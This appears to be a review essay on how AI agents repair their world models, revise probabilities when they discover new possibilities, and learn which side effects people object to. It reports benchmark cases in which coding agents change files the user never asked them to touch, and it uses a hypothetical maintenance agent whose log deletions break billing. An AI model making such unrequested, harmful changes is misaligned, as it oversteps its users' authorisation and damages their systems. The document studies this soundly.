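HYDRA can change a number on its list, but it can't add an event or a new condition. In one ScienceBirds test, hitting the lower pig made a platform collapse, and the falling blocks then shielded the other pig. No number on the list described this. HYDRA didn't learn why its original order failed, but it got around the problem by moving the task it had attempted first to the end of its task list, so that it shot at the other pig first. The agent stopped winning altogether without this change and won some games again with it, limited by a difficult shot that succeeded only about half the time.

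*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines a rule-based planner with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn reward. The agent follows the planner's plan until an action doesn't have its expected effects. It then uses reinforcement learning to find a way past that step and returns to the plan.

In a Minecraft-like test world, the agent at first extracted rubber from ordinary trees. After a change, only a new kind of tree produced rubber, and the agent had to stand one block away from it and place a tap in the gap. The agent's rules had no term for standing one block away, so no combination of its existing terms could describe the solution. A method like FoolMeTwice's would fail here because it builds its conditions from terms the agent already has.

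The planner is used to measure the learner's progress. The agent earns 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the planner can complete the task. It loses 350 points if it gets past the failed step but has wasted materials it needs later, and 1 point for each step that leads to neither outcome. It also tries new actions and approaches new objects more often than it would by chance. With the best version of this exploration, the agent took about 28,500 steps on average to learn the rubber task and then succeeded in 95% of episodes. Two methods that started from an already trained neural network never learned the task.

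RAPid-Learn can therefore recover from a change that its rules can't describe, but it doesn't correct the rules. In the published procedure, the agent tries the original action first each time and uses the learned routine only after that action fails. A maintenance agent that worked this way would delete the logs on every new server before applying the remedy. Goel and colleagues propose turning the routine into a rule for the planner in future work.

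### EMPIRIC writes the missing mechanism

By September 2026, researchers had an agent that could add new terms to its own model. In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5 a physics engine that predicts how solid objects move and collide but does not model glue, wind or boiling water. The agent writes Python code that adds these mechanisms, and the engine still handles everything else.

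The added code can track things that the robot can't observe. Suppose two glued blocks come apart in one lift and hold together in another, although they look the same both times. No setting of the engine's existing parameters explains both results. The agent can add a variable that counts how long the blocks have been touching, and a rule that bonds them once the count passes a threshold. It then has to estimate the threshold from the lifts it has recorded.

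The agent replays its recorded actions in the edited simulator with different values and gives more weight to those that reproduce what happened. This produces a range of plausible values, each with a probability. In the simulated tests, the agent drew 16 samples from its beliefs about these values and the current state of the scene, then simulated each candidate plan in all 16. If a plan works in 12 of them, its estimated chance of success is 75%. The agent then decides whether that is high enough or whether to run an experiment first.

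During a plan, the agent checks conditions it expects to hold, such as two blocks being attached. By default, the plan stops if a condition holds in fewer than half of the samples once the agent has accounted for its latest observations. The agent can then change the plan, run an experiment, re-estimate the values or rewrite the code.

Liang and colleagues tested this in five simulated worlds. The tasks were to topple dominoes, glue blocks into a bridge, float a box with balloons, boil jugs of water, and blow a ball to a target with fans. Each agent had five runs in each world, and a run counted as solved only if the agent completed every training and test task. All the agents used the same language model.

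| Agent | Runs solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| **EMPIRIC** | 25 |
| Agent with the true mechanisms and their values | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit handling of uncertainty | 21 |
| EMPIRIC without built-in estimation of values | 20 |
| Agent with no simulator supplied | 16 |
| Agent that writes a whole model of its own | 16 |
| Agent with the scene and the engine's code, but not EMPIRIC's tools | 14 |

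Learning the mechanisms usually took extra interaction. Compared with the agent that had the true mechanisms, EMPIRIC used 12% to 18% more steps in three worlds and 74% more in the boiling task, but 8% fewer with the fans.

The weaker agents also sometimes built models. One that had no simulator estimated the wind's force and simulated ways to brake the ball. Many of the failures came from extending a pattern too far. Several agents had seen a straight row of dominoes fall and assumed that a curved row would fall the same way, without considering that an angled hit can rotate a domino instead of knocking it over. EMPIRIC's physics engine already covers such collisions, so its agent had less to learn.

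Keeping track of uncertainty helped most when a mistake couldn't be undone. The robot can't recapture a balloon after releasing it, and a balloon that reaches the ceiling bursts. The version of EMPIRIC without built-in estimation solved two of five balloon runs, and the version without explicit uncertainty solved three. All five failures were burst balloons. In one, the agent relied on a simulation that left 15 millimetres of clearance, although the box had previously overshot by more than that. In the boiling and fan tasks, both reduced versions solved every run, sometimes in fewer steps than the full version.

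EMPIRIC also needs more computing time. A typical run took 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the agent with no simulator. The researchers supplied the shape of every object in the scene, which an agent in an unfamiliar house would have to work out itself. Each run had only one test task, so the results give little evidence of how well a learned model would perform over months of varied tasks.

EMPIRIC's probabilities also cover only the values within one program, not the possibility that the program has the wrong mechanism. The agent could become nearly certain how long glue takes to cure even though a magnet is holding the blocks together. Large prediction errors can prompt it to rewrite the code, but it would still need a way to decide how much probability to reserve for a mechanism it has not thought of.

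### When several causes fit one surprise

A model can reproduce a surprising observation exactly and still have the wrong cause. *Adapting to Novelties in Numeric Planning* (Aharoni, Benyamin and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent believes that an action adds 1 to a number *x*. The world has changed, and the action now also adds a second number, *y*. When *x* and *y* are both 1, the agent expects *x* to become 2 but observes 3. At least three formulas fit that observation, and the table shows what each predicts in two further tests.

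| Possible formula | *x* = 1, *y* = 1 | *x* = 1, *y* = 5 | *x* = 2, *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3*x* | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| *x* + *y* + 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Repeating the action with both numbers at 1 would never distinguish these formulas. Changing *y* to 5 shows whether the result depends on *y*, and changing *x* to 2 distinguishes the other two formulas.

An agent that considers more kinds of formula can describe more kinds of change, but it needs more data to choose among the formulas. A linear formula in one variable has two unknown coefficients, and one in three variables has four. Adding the squares and pairwise products of those three variables brings the total to ten. Without other information, the agent needs at least as many suitably varied observations as there are coefficients. Aharoni and colleagues' agent can fit several types of formula to its data and keep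 whichever fits best, so a simple change doesn't require as much data as a complicated one.

Good performance after a repair is also weak evidence that the agent has found the cause. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) tested an early form of HYDRA's method in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*. They changed the pole's length together with either gravity or the cart's mass. The agent returned to its best performance in about 20 episodes, but the paper's two example repairs each change only one number in the agent's model. One lengthens the pole by 0.3, and the other increases gravity by 1. Such an incomplete repair may be accurate enough to balance the pole in the situations the agent has met, but fail in others.

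Mohan and colleagues defend looking for a single cause by arguing that independent faults rarely occur together. If two such faults each have a 1 in 100 chance of appearing, both will appear only 1 time in 10,000. This argument is good when a correct model has recently become outdated, but weaker when the model had many gaps from the beginning, because an unfamiliar situation can expose two of them at once.

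An experiment can separate two explanations only if they predict different observations for something the agent is able to do. EMPIRIC scores possible experiments on this basis:

information = *H*(average of *r*) − average of *H*(*r*)

Here *r* is the probability that one sample from the agent's beliefs gives to a particular outcome. *H* is the entropy of that probability, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when it is a coin toss. Suppose 8 of the 16 samples give a domino a 100% chance of falling and the other 8 give it a 0% chance. The average probability is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each sample has an entropy of 0, so the experiment scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If all 16 samples give the domino a 50% chance of falling, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. The outcome is just as hard to predict, but seeing it would not favour any sample over another.

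Liang and colleagues also tried EMPIRIC on a real robot, which had to learn the strength of a fan and the masses of two dominoes. The agent first aimed the fan at a green domino, because its samples gave the most varied predictions for that test. The domino stayed still, which could mean that it was heavy, that it gripped the table well or that the fan was weak. The agent then tried a grey domino, which toppled and moved about 12 centimetres, showing that the fan was strong enough to move a domino.

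The two experiments still set no upper limit on the green domino's mass, since a heavier one would also have stayed where it was. The agent's estimate of about 0.3 kilograms depended on a prior assumption that neither domino weighed more than 0.4. But the agent had learned enough to predict that the fan could not blow the green domino into a more distant target, so it placed the grey one upwind to knock the green one in. It predicted a slide of 10.1 centimetres, give or take 2.3, and the measured slide was 9.9. This was a single run, but it shows that an agent can sometimes make a good plan without settling every question about the cause.

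The deleted logs would raise the same difficulty if someone had installed a new version of the billing program in the hour before the failure. The agent could then run two tests on a copy of the server, where a failed job does no harm. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Cause of the failure | Restore the logs, keep the new version | Leave the logs deleted, return to the old version |
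|---|---|---|
| The deletion alone | Job works | Job fails |
| The new version alone | Job fails | Job works |
| Either one would have been enough | Job fails | Job fails |
| Only the two together | Job works | Job works |

An agent that ran only the first test and saw the job work might blame the deletion alone, when deleting the logs may have been safe until the update because the old version never read them. The second test shows which explanation is right, and therefore which other servers are at risk. If the old version also needs the logs, the agent has to protect them on every server that runs billing. If only the new version needs them, servers with the old version are safe for now, and the agent should check again whenever one is updated.

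## What to believe after discovering a missing possibility

Once the maintenance agent learns that deleting old logs can break billing, it has to estimate how likely this is on the next server and decide whether the discovery changes its other beliefs about deletion.

Suppose that before the failure, the agent had considered only two results of deleting old logs. It gave a probability of 0.9 to the disk staying clear for a month and 0.1 to the disk filling up sooner. It had not considered that the deletion might break a billing job.

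### Why ordinary updating cannot help

The standard way to learn from evidence is Bayesian updating, or conditionalisation. When an agent learns that *A* is true, its new probability for *B* should be its old probability for *B* given *A*:

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*)

In effect, the agent crosses out the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. If it learns that the disk did not stay clear, it crosses out that possibility, which had a probability of 0.9, and scales the remaining 0.1 up to 1. This procedure can't add possibilities to the list, and because the list never included a billing failure, the formula has no initial probability for one.

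Listing the failure with a probability of zero wouldn't help either, because scaling up zero still gives zero. If the evidence is the billing failure itself, P(*A*) is zero and the agent would have to divide by zero.

The agent could discard its probabilities and start again, but it would lose what it had learned about how quickly disks fill up.

### Reverse Bayesianism

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed a way to keep that knowledge. Under their rule, the agent moves some probability from the old possibilities to the new one but keeps the ratios between the old ones the same. In this example, a billing failure counts as a separate outcome whatever the disk does afterwards. If the agent gives it a probability of 0.2, 0.8 is left for the other two outcomes. Their probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, so they become 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

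The name comes from running the calculation backwards. If the agent later learns that billing is safe on a particular server, ordinary updating removes the possibility that had probability 0.2 and returns the other probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1.

Karni and Vierø define a state as a full list of what each available act would lead to. An agent that can delete or compress the logs, with two possible results for each, has four states to consider. Its awareness can then grow in three ways:

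| Discovery | Example | Effect on the states | Effect on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New consequence** | A billing job can fail | Four states become nine | Old states shrink in proportion |
| **New act** | The agent can move logs to another disk | Each state splits in two, making eight | Each old state's probability is divided between its two parts |
| **New link** | The agent knew that jobs could fail, but thought deleting logs could never cause it | The list stays the same, but some impossible states become possible | States that were already possible shrink in proportion |

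Karni and Vierø use yellow fever as an example of a newly discovered link. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but did not know that the bowls helped to spread it.

The rule follows from assumptions about how a rational agent chooses. At any one level of awareness, the agent maximises expected utility. Under the axiom of invariant risk preferences, a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles over outcomes it already knew. For example, an agent that preferred a guaranteed 20 gigabytes of free space to an even chance of 50 or nothing still does after learning about billing.

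Another axiom, awareness consistency, fixes the ratio. If two acts have the same result as each other in every newly discovered state, the discovery must not change the agent's preference between them. Suppose one bet yields 1 unit of utility if the disk stays clear, and another yields 9 units if it fills up early. Both have an expected utility of 0.9, so the agent is indifferent between them. Neither yields anything if billing fails, so the agent must remain indifferent after discovering that possibility. It can do so only if it still thinks a clear disk is nine times as likely as an early refill. A similar axiom covers new acts.

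Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, credit Dominiak and Tserenjigmid with showing that the theory's assumption of invariant risk preferences, originally thought necessary, already follows from the other axioms.

### Where the 0.2 comes from

Reverse Bayesianism is equally compatible with 0.01 or 0.6 in place of 0.2. Karni and Vierø argue that this is no worse than ordinary Bayesianism, which doesn't supply an agent's starting probabilities either. In both theories, an observer can infer these probabilities from the agent's choices. That is enough for an economist who wants to describe the agent, but the agent needs a number before it can choose. It might get one by learning that a fifth of the company's servers run a job that reads old logs.

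*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) also assumes that the agent learns this number when it makes the discovery. It further assumes act independence, which means that the result of one act carries no information about what another would have done. The agent can therefore divide the new probability among combinations of results by multiplying the probabilities of the individual results.

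Suppose the agent learns that, on a given server, deleting logs has a 0.2 chance of breaking billing and compressing them has a 0.05 chance. The table compares act independence with the case where compressing breaks billing only on servers where deleting would also break it.

| What would break billing | Act independence | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Only deleting | 0.19 | 0.15 |
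| Only compressing | 0.04 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Suppose deletion has broken billing and the agent is considering compressing instead. If it assumes act independence, it would still put the risk of compressing at 0.05, whereas with a shared cause the risk is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, five times as high.

Chakravarty and colleagues accept that the assumption suits only some acts. Whether fracking contaminates groundwater is probably independent of whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. But the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. Deleting and compressing logs are more like the HIV case, because both are dangerous where a program reads the logs. The agent needs to know how strongly the results are correlated, which it could learn by finding out how the program reads the logs.

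### When the new possibility is evidence about the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not always require an agent to keep the old ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. A new possibility can be relevant to how likely the old ones are compared with each other, just as an observation can. A rational agent takes relevant considerations into account, so it will sometimes have to change the ratios.

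In one example, someone's partner claims to be working late, but the person sees the partner go into their best friend's house. The person becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now looks less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although the person has seen nothing more.

The maintenance agent could be in the same position. Suppose it finds a log directory that no program has opened for three weeks, and is estimating whether the directory is abandoned or still in use. It starts with even odds and assumes that an abandoned directory would always go unopened for that long, while one in use would do so one time in nine. The odds are then 9 to 1 that the directory is abandoned, which gives a probability of 0.9 for abandoned and 0.1 for in use.

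The agent then realizes that some programs run only once a month. A directory read only by a monthly program could easily go unread for three weeks, so the agent raises its estimate of how often a directory in use goes unread that long from one time in nine to one in three. The odds against the directory being in use fall to 3 to 1, and the probability that it is in use rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Under reverse Bayesianism, the agent would have to leave that probability at 0.1 and would be too willing to delete the files.

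A defender of the rule could reply that the agent was just careless, because it knew that companies send monthly bills and so should have allowed for monthly programs from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer a similar objection that a person may have most of what an inference needs and still lack one link, which the new idea provides. When a language-model agent is surprised, it probably already knew most of what it needed to foresee the outcome in most cases, so the dispute affects how many surprises the rule would cover.

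Another reply is that "in use" means something different once the agent has thought of monthly programs, so the old proposition's probability never changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc. The reply would also mean that the rule rarely applies, since almost any discovery could change what the old propositions mean.

In the most promising defence, the agent first adds the new possibility while keeping the old ratio, then revises the ratio as a separate piece of learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the revision. That seems less of a problem for the log directory, because the agent would be redoing an old calculation with a better estimate. But it can do this only if it still has the observation that the files went unread for three weeks. If it kept only the 0.9 and 0.1, preserving the ratio may be the best it can do.

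Steele and Stefánsson, who criticize the rule, still think it holds when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. They also allow that it may be defensible in the restricted setting Karni and Vierø had in mind. The original example meets the first condition because whether deletion breaks billing has little to do with how quickly a disk fills up, so 0.72 and 0.08 are reasonable.

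Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity. It requires only that the agent's old probabilities stay the same on the assumption that one of its old possibilities is true. When a discovery only subdivides an old possibility, as with monthly programs, the rule requires every old probability to stay the same, so the log directory is a counterexample to it too. They leave open whether a rational agent can break the weaker rule when the new possibility excludes all the old ones.

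### Identical beliefs that should change differently

Mahtani (2021) uses two cases in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* to raise a different problem. In one, a guest in a shared flat hears singing from the shower. The guest knows of a landlord and one tenant, Bob, and thinks each is equally likely to be the singer. Then the guest realizes there may be another tenant.

In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin. An onlooker believes that the tails side of such coins always shows a lion, then learns that some show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in both cases, these would be sensible beliefs:

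| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant is singing | Not considered | 0.2 |
| Coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin lands lion side up | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Coin lands Stonehenge side up | Not considered | 0.2 |

The guest still considers the landlord and Bob equally likely, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6. The onlooker still considers heads and tails equally likely, so only the lion loses probability. Yet their earlier beliefs had the same structure, with a probability of 0.5 for both "Bob" and "a tenant", and for both "lion" and "tails". A rule that uses only those earlier probabilities can't give the right answer in both cases. Keeping all the old ratios would be even worse, because "Bob" and "a tenant" would have to stay equally likely, which leaves no probability for another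 tenant.

Mahtani concludes that people can have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A guest on a first visit to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Something already in their minds before the discovery must explain the difference, and it should also guide how they revise their probabilities.

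Roussos (2024) replies in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that becoming aware of something involves both revising one's set of possibilities and extending one's beliefs to cover the revised set. Reverse Bayesianism is a proposal about extending beliefs. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that philosophers need an account of how the set changes before they can state such a proposal properly.

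The maintenance agent would face the same ambiguity if it gave a probability of 0.1 to "deleting logs breaks something" when the only breakage it had thought of was a failed search tool. If the 0.1 came from records in which one deletion in ten broke something, discovering that deletion can also break billing shouldn't raise it, because the records already include any billing failures, as with the coin. If the 0.1 was an estimate for the search tool alone, the agent should raise it to account for billing, as with the other tenant. The agent can't tell which case applies from the number alone, so it also needs to know where the number came from.

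### Rules that allow more change

Karni and colleagues generalised the original rule to cover discoveries that also eliminate an old possibility. In their example, an injured athlete believes that a painkiller gives a 50% chance of competing next month. The athlete then learns that the drug is highly addictive, so anyone who takes it will need rehabilitation next month and may never compete again. This discovery adds a new outcome and removes an old one. Under the generalised rule, only the old states that remain possible have to keep their relative probabilities.

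The order in which the athlete adds and rules out possibilities can matter if they have to decide partway through. An athlete who has added the risk of never competing again, but hasn't yet ruled out competing next month, might still take the drug.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) covers discoveries that arrive together with evidence. For example, a patient thinks disease A has a probability of 1/2, and diseases B and C have 1/4 each. The doctor then says that C has two variants and that the patient's tests rule out one of them. The patient had never considered the variants, so ordinary updating doesn't apply. Under Piermont's rule, which he calls extended Bayesianism, the patient first divides the old probability of C between the variants, then updates as usual. With an equal split, each variant gets 1/8. Ruling one out leaves a total of 7/8, and dividing by that total gives 4/7 for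 A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C.

A is still twice as likely as B, but it is now four times as likely as C, up from twice. Piermont's rule allows the ratio between two old possibilities to change only when the evidence rules out part of one of them, and a possibility that the evidence leaves whole can't become less likely relative to the other. The patient decides how to divide C's probability between its variants. If the evidence rules out part of every old possibility, the rule imposes almost no limits, except that anything with a probability of zero stays at zero. Piermont compares such a discovery to a paradigm shift.

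His rule still wouldn't let the maintenance agent cut its odds that the unread directory is unused from 9:1 to 3:1. Thinking of monthly programs doesn't rule out any possibility, so the agent would have to keep the probability that the directory is in use at 0.1.

Schipper (2025) proposes a rule that could allow it. The agent has several sets of prior beliefs, with a degree of confidence in each, and uses the set it trusts most. Discovering a new possibility can change which set it trusts most, so an agent that trusted its odds of 9 to 1 only slightly more than a rival estimate of 3 to 1 might switch to the rival. This flexibility means the rule gives less guidance, because the result depends on which rival beliefs the agent had and how much it trusted them.

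### Leaving room for something else

An agent could avoid some of these difficulties by including "something else" in its list from the beginning. Philosophers call this a catch-all. Suppose the maintenance agent had started with 0.72 for a clear disk, 0.08 for an early refill and 0.2 for something else. When it learned about billing, it could divide the 0.2 into 0.15 for a billing failure and 0.05 for anything still unknown. The other two probabilities would stay the same, and the agent could keep using ordinary updating.

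de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, uses catch-alls to defend orthodox Bayesianism. The case against it has been that accommodating new possibilities requires a catch-all, and that nobody can justify a particular probability for an outcome with no content. De Canson denies that this is a good reason to abandon the orthodox view. On de Canson's account, becoming aware of a possibility always means dividing an old one more finely, so the agent gets better at telling possibilities apart but its overall space of possibilities stays the same.

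Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all, because the agent would seem to need to grasp every possibility to know which ones were left over. They accept that an agent's list of possibilities may include vague entries, but not that rationality requires such an entry.

A software agent can easily add "something else" to its list of possibilities, but it's hard to choose a probability for that entry. The entry is also of limited use in planning, because it gives the agent a reason to keep a backup but no reason to look at the billing job in particular.

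Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, ask how an agent should value an outcome it can't describe. They add a consequence, *x*, meaning "none of the above", and give it a utility as well as a probability. Economists infer utilities from choices between bets, which make sense only if someone can settle them. Nobody could deliver an unknown outcome when only familiar things had happened, but a person can promise to deliver whatever new outcome turns up, if one does. Choices between such promises show how much someone fears or welcomes the unknown.

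They illustrate the theory with an established medicine and a new one that works better but may have unknown side effects. The maintenance agent would face a similar choice between an old clean-up tool and a new one:

| | Frees the space | Fails to free it | Something unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old tool** | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| **New tool** | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the old tool has an expected utility of 0.85. The new tool has an expected utility of 0.92 plus 0.05 times the utility of the unknown. An agent that values the unknown at −5 calculates 0.67 for the new tool and chooses the old one. An agent that considers the unknown no worse than failure calculates at least 0.92 and chooses the new one. The old tool is the better choice only if the unknown's utility is below −1.4. An agent that leaves the unknown out of its calculation would always choose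 the new tool.

After discovering one unforeseen consequence, an agent may expect to find fewer others, more others, or the same number as before. As explorers mapped the Earth, they had fewer regions left to find. The discovery of DNA's structure answered some questions but showed scientists how much more there was to learn. The billing failure seems more like the DNA case, because it shows that a program can depend on old logs, so other programs may too.

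### What past surprises can justify

An agent's own record gives it some basis for the probability of the unknown. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, endorses an argument by Grant and Quiggin that people who have repeatedly become aware of new things should infer that there are more to come. He also examines a formula that turns the record into a number:

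chance that the next outcome is of a new kind = (α*k* + θ) / (*n* + θ)

Here *n* is the number of outcomes so far and *k* is the number of different kinds among them. The number θ reflects how much novelty the agent expected at the start, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) reflects how much each past surprise makes the agent expect another.

Suppose the agent has completed 50 clean-ups and seen 6 kinds of outcome, and uses α = 0.5 and θ = 1. The chance that the next outcome is of a new kind is 4/51, or about 7.8%. If it had seen only 2 kinds, the chance would be about 3.9%. If α were 0, the chance would be about 2% in both cases, because the number of kinds already seen would not affect it.

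A matching formula gives each outcome the agent has already seen a probability of (its count − α) / (*n* + θ). If the 51st clean-up produces a seventh kind of outcome, the chance of seeing that kind again next time is 0.5/52, or about 1%, and the chance of yet another new kind rises to about 8.7%. Reverse Bayesianism leaves open how much probability to give a newly discovered outcome, and this formula supplies that number, at least when the agent discovers the outcome by seeing it happen. Schipper shows that the formula also keeps the old outcomes' relative probabilities when a new one appears.

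The agent still has to choose α and θ, and the record can be misleading. The formula doesn't account for the order of events, so a surprise from the first week counts as much as one from yesterday, which is a poor assumption if the agent has just moved to unfamiliar servers. The count also leaves out surprises the agent didn't notice. A maintenance agent that stopped watching as soon as it had cleared each disk could break billing several times and still record 50 ordinary clean-ups.

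The formula also doesn't estimate how bad the next surprise will be. Six harmless surprises are weak evidence that the seventh will be harmless, especially if the agent is starting to delete more important files. The agent needs a separate estimate of the harm to decide how much caution is worthwhile. If it expects an unknown outcome to lose 20 units on average, and the chance of one is 7.8%, then a precaution that would prevent the loss is worthwhile as long as the precaution itself loses no more than about 1.6 units. Such a precaution might be keeping a copy of the logs or asking someone before deleting them.

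## Learning that a side effect was unwanted

An agent can correctly predict every effect of an action and still not know that someone will object to one of them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to append one file to another and renumber the lines, using a script that can safely be run more than once. The agent empties the source file so that a second run won't add the same text again. It explains this in a comment in the script, so it knew what the command would do, but the user had never asked it to change that file.

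The benchmark contains 150 tasks of this kind. The agents completed 95% of them on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. Agents should cause harm less often in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm.

### What the agent is missing

In their survey of negative side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may not know about one in advance. First, side effects are hard to list beforehand. Second, an agent may work in places unlike those where its designers tested it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only once people in Asia were using such machines. Third, many side effects are bad only because of what a particular user wants. Deleting year-old logs may be fine at a company that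 keeps copies but unacceptable at one that doesn't, and the agent could not learn which company it was working for from a more accurate model of disks and files.

The survey classifies side effects by seven properties, which the table applies to the billing failure.

| Property | What it describes | The billing failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | From mild to safety-critical | Serious, but not dangerous |
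| **Reversibility** | Whether anyone can undo it | Reversible while a backup exists |
| **Avoidability** | Whether the agent can do its task without it | Avoidable if the agent compresses the logs |
| **Frequency** | How often it occurs | Rare overall, common on servers that run billing |
| **Stochasticity** | Whether it always follows from its conditions | Certain if billing needs a deleted file |
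| **Observability** | Whether the agent can see it or its conditions | The agent sees the missing file but not the failed job |
| **Exclusivity** | Whether it stops the agent from finishing | The agent still frees the space |

Exclusivity makes the billing failure hard to recognise, because a side effect that doesn't block the task gives the agent less reason to investigate. Observability affects how much help the agent needs. If a person points out the harm, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that lead to it, such as which program reads the file. To recognise the harm without help, it would need much broader knowledge of what people care about.

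### Asking, watching and trying things out

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed that an agent should learn a penalty for side effects after deployment. A longer paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), compares several sources of information about that penalty.

| Source | How it works | What it requires | Bias or gap |
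|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact penalty** | A person scores actions that the agent picks at random | Precise numbers, which people find hard to give | The scores may be wrong |
| **Approval** | A person accepts or rejects actions picked at random | Many judgements about isolated actions | A strict reviewer doesn't separate mild from severe harm, and a lenient one lets mild harm pass |
| **Correction** | A person watches the agent and replaces any unacceptable action | Constant attention | The agent treats every other action in that situation as unacceptable |
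| **Demonstration** | A person does the whole task and the agent compares this with its own plan | Less supervision, but someone has to do the task | The agent treats every difference as harmful and learns nothing about situations the person didn't enter |
| **Exploration** | The agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives penalties | A simulator in which designers have already set the penalties | The agent mostly sees situations close to its usual route |

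Suppose three of the maintenance agent's five possible actions are harmless. A person stops the agent from deleting the logs and tells it to compress them, which identifies one harmless action. The agent then labels the other four as harmful and is wrong about two of them. Demonstrations can mislead it in a similar way. If an engineer always lists the files before compressing them out of habit, the agent may conclude that its own first step was harmful.

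### What the simulations found

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these sources in two simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to push a box across a 15-by-15 grid as quickly as possible. The penalty was 10 for pushing it over one type of surface and 5 for another. In the other world, a car lost 2 points for each slow move and 1 for each fast one. Driving fast through a puddle brought a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. Each world had five layouts, and the researchers averaged their results over 100 trials.

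When the agent could avoid all the side effects, it needed the fewest examples if it learned from corrections. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced the harm after 500 questions. Lenient approval did less well because it gave the agent no information about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more of them didn't always help. The agent learned about equally well whether it explored by choosing a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, probably because only the situations near its usual route mattered for its task.

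Strict approval became less effective when the agent couldn't avoid every side effect. The agent then needed to choose the milder harm, but it couldn't tell from the feedback which one that was.

Five hundred questions is a lot for the box-pushing world, where the agent learned from only two features: whether it was pushing the box and what surface it was on. An agent on a company's servers would have many more features to consider, and its users would probably stop answering long before the five-hundredth question.

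An agent might need less feedback if it could choose which kind to ask for. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, built an agent that groups similar situations and asks more questions about groups where its earlier beliefs were wrong. It chooses the kind of feedback by considering how much effort each kind takes and how likely the person is to give it. The options include having the person choose the safer of two actions and tracking where the person looks.

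In four simulated worlds, this agent caused about as little harm as the best alternative, or less. Giving demonstrations before corrections worked better in a box-pushing task, but the reverse order worked better in a task with breakable vases. In three of the worlds, a program generated the answers. The method assumes that every answer is immediate and accurate.

People sometimes disagree about whether a side effect was authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* asked three people to judge whether a user had authorised various changes by an agent. The reviewers reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark's rule on 72 of those, but they reached no majority on some others. An agent that learned from only one of these reviewers could adopt a preference that the others didn't share.

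### Limiting what the main task can lose

Once it has feedback, the agent follows three steps:

1. It records a penalty for each action it has learned about. An approved action gets 0, and a rejected one gets a fixed penalty, which was 10 in the simulations.
2. It trains a model to predict penalties for actions and situations that nobody has judged.
3. It makes a new plan, using the predicted penalties.

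The new plan has to balance two aims, because avoiding harm may make the task slower. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the main task priority but allow it to lose a set amount of performance, called the slack. The agent chooses the plan π that does the following:

minimise *N*(π), subject to *C*(π) − *C*\* ≤ δ

Here *N*(π) is the plan's total predicted penalty, *C*(π) is its expected cost on the main task, *C*\* is the lowest cost any plan could achieve, and δ is the slack.

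Suppose the maintenance agent has three ways to free space. It can delete the logs, which breaks billing. It can compress them, which slows engineers who search them. Or it can move them to another disk and leave a link, which harms nobody. The last two columns show the penalties it would learn from a strict reviewer, who rejects all harm, and a lenient one, who rejects only severe harm.

| Plan | Minutes | True penalty | Learned from strict approval | Learned from lenient approval |
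|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete** | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Compress** | 12 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| **Move** | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fastest plan takes 5 minutes. With a slack of 10, the agent can consider plans of up to 15 minutes, so moving the logs is too slow. An agent that knows the true penalties compresses the logs. After learning from strict approval, the agent rates deleting and compressing as equally bad. The method breaks ties in favour of the main task, so the agent deletes the logs, which breaks billing.

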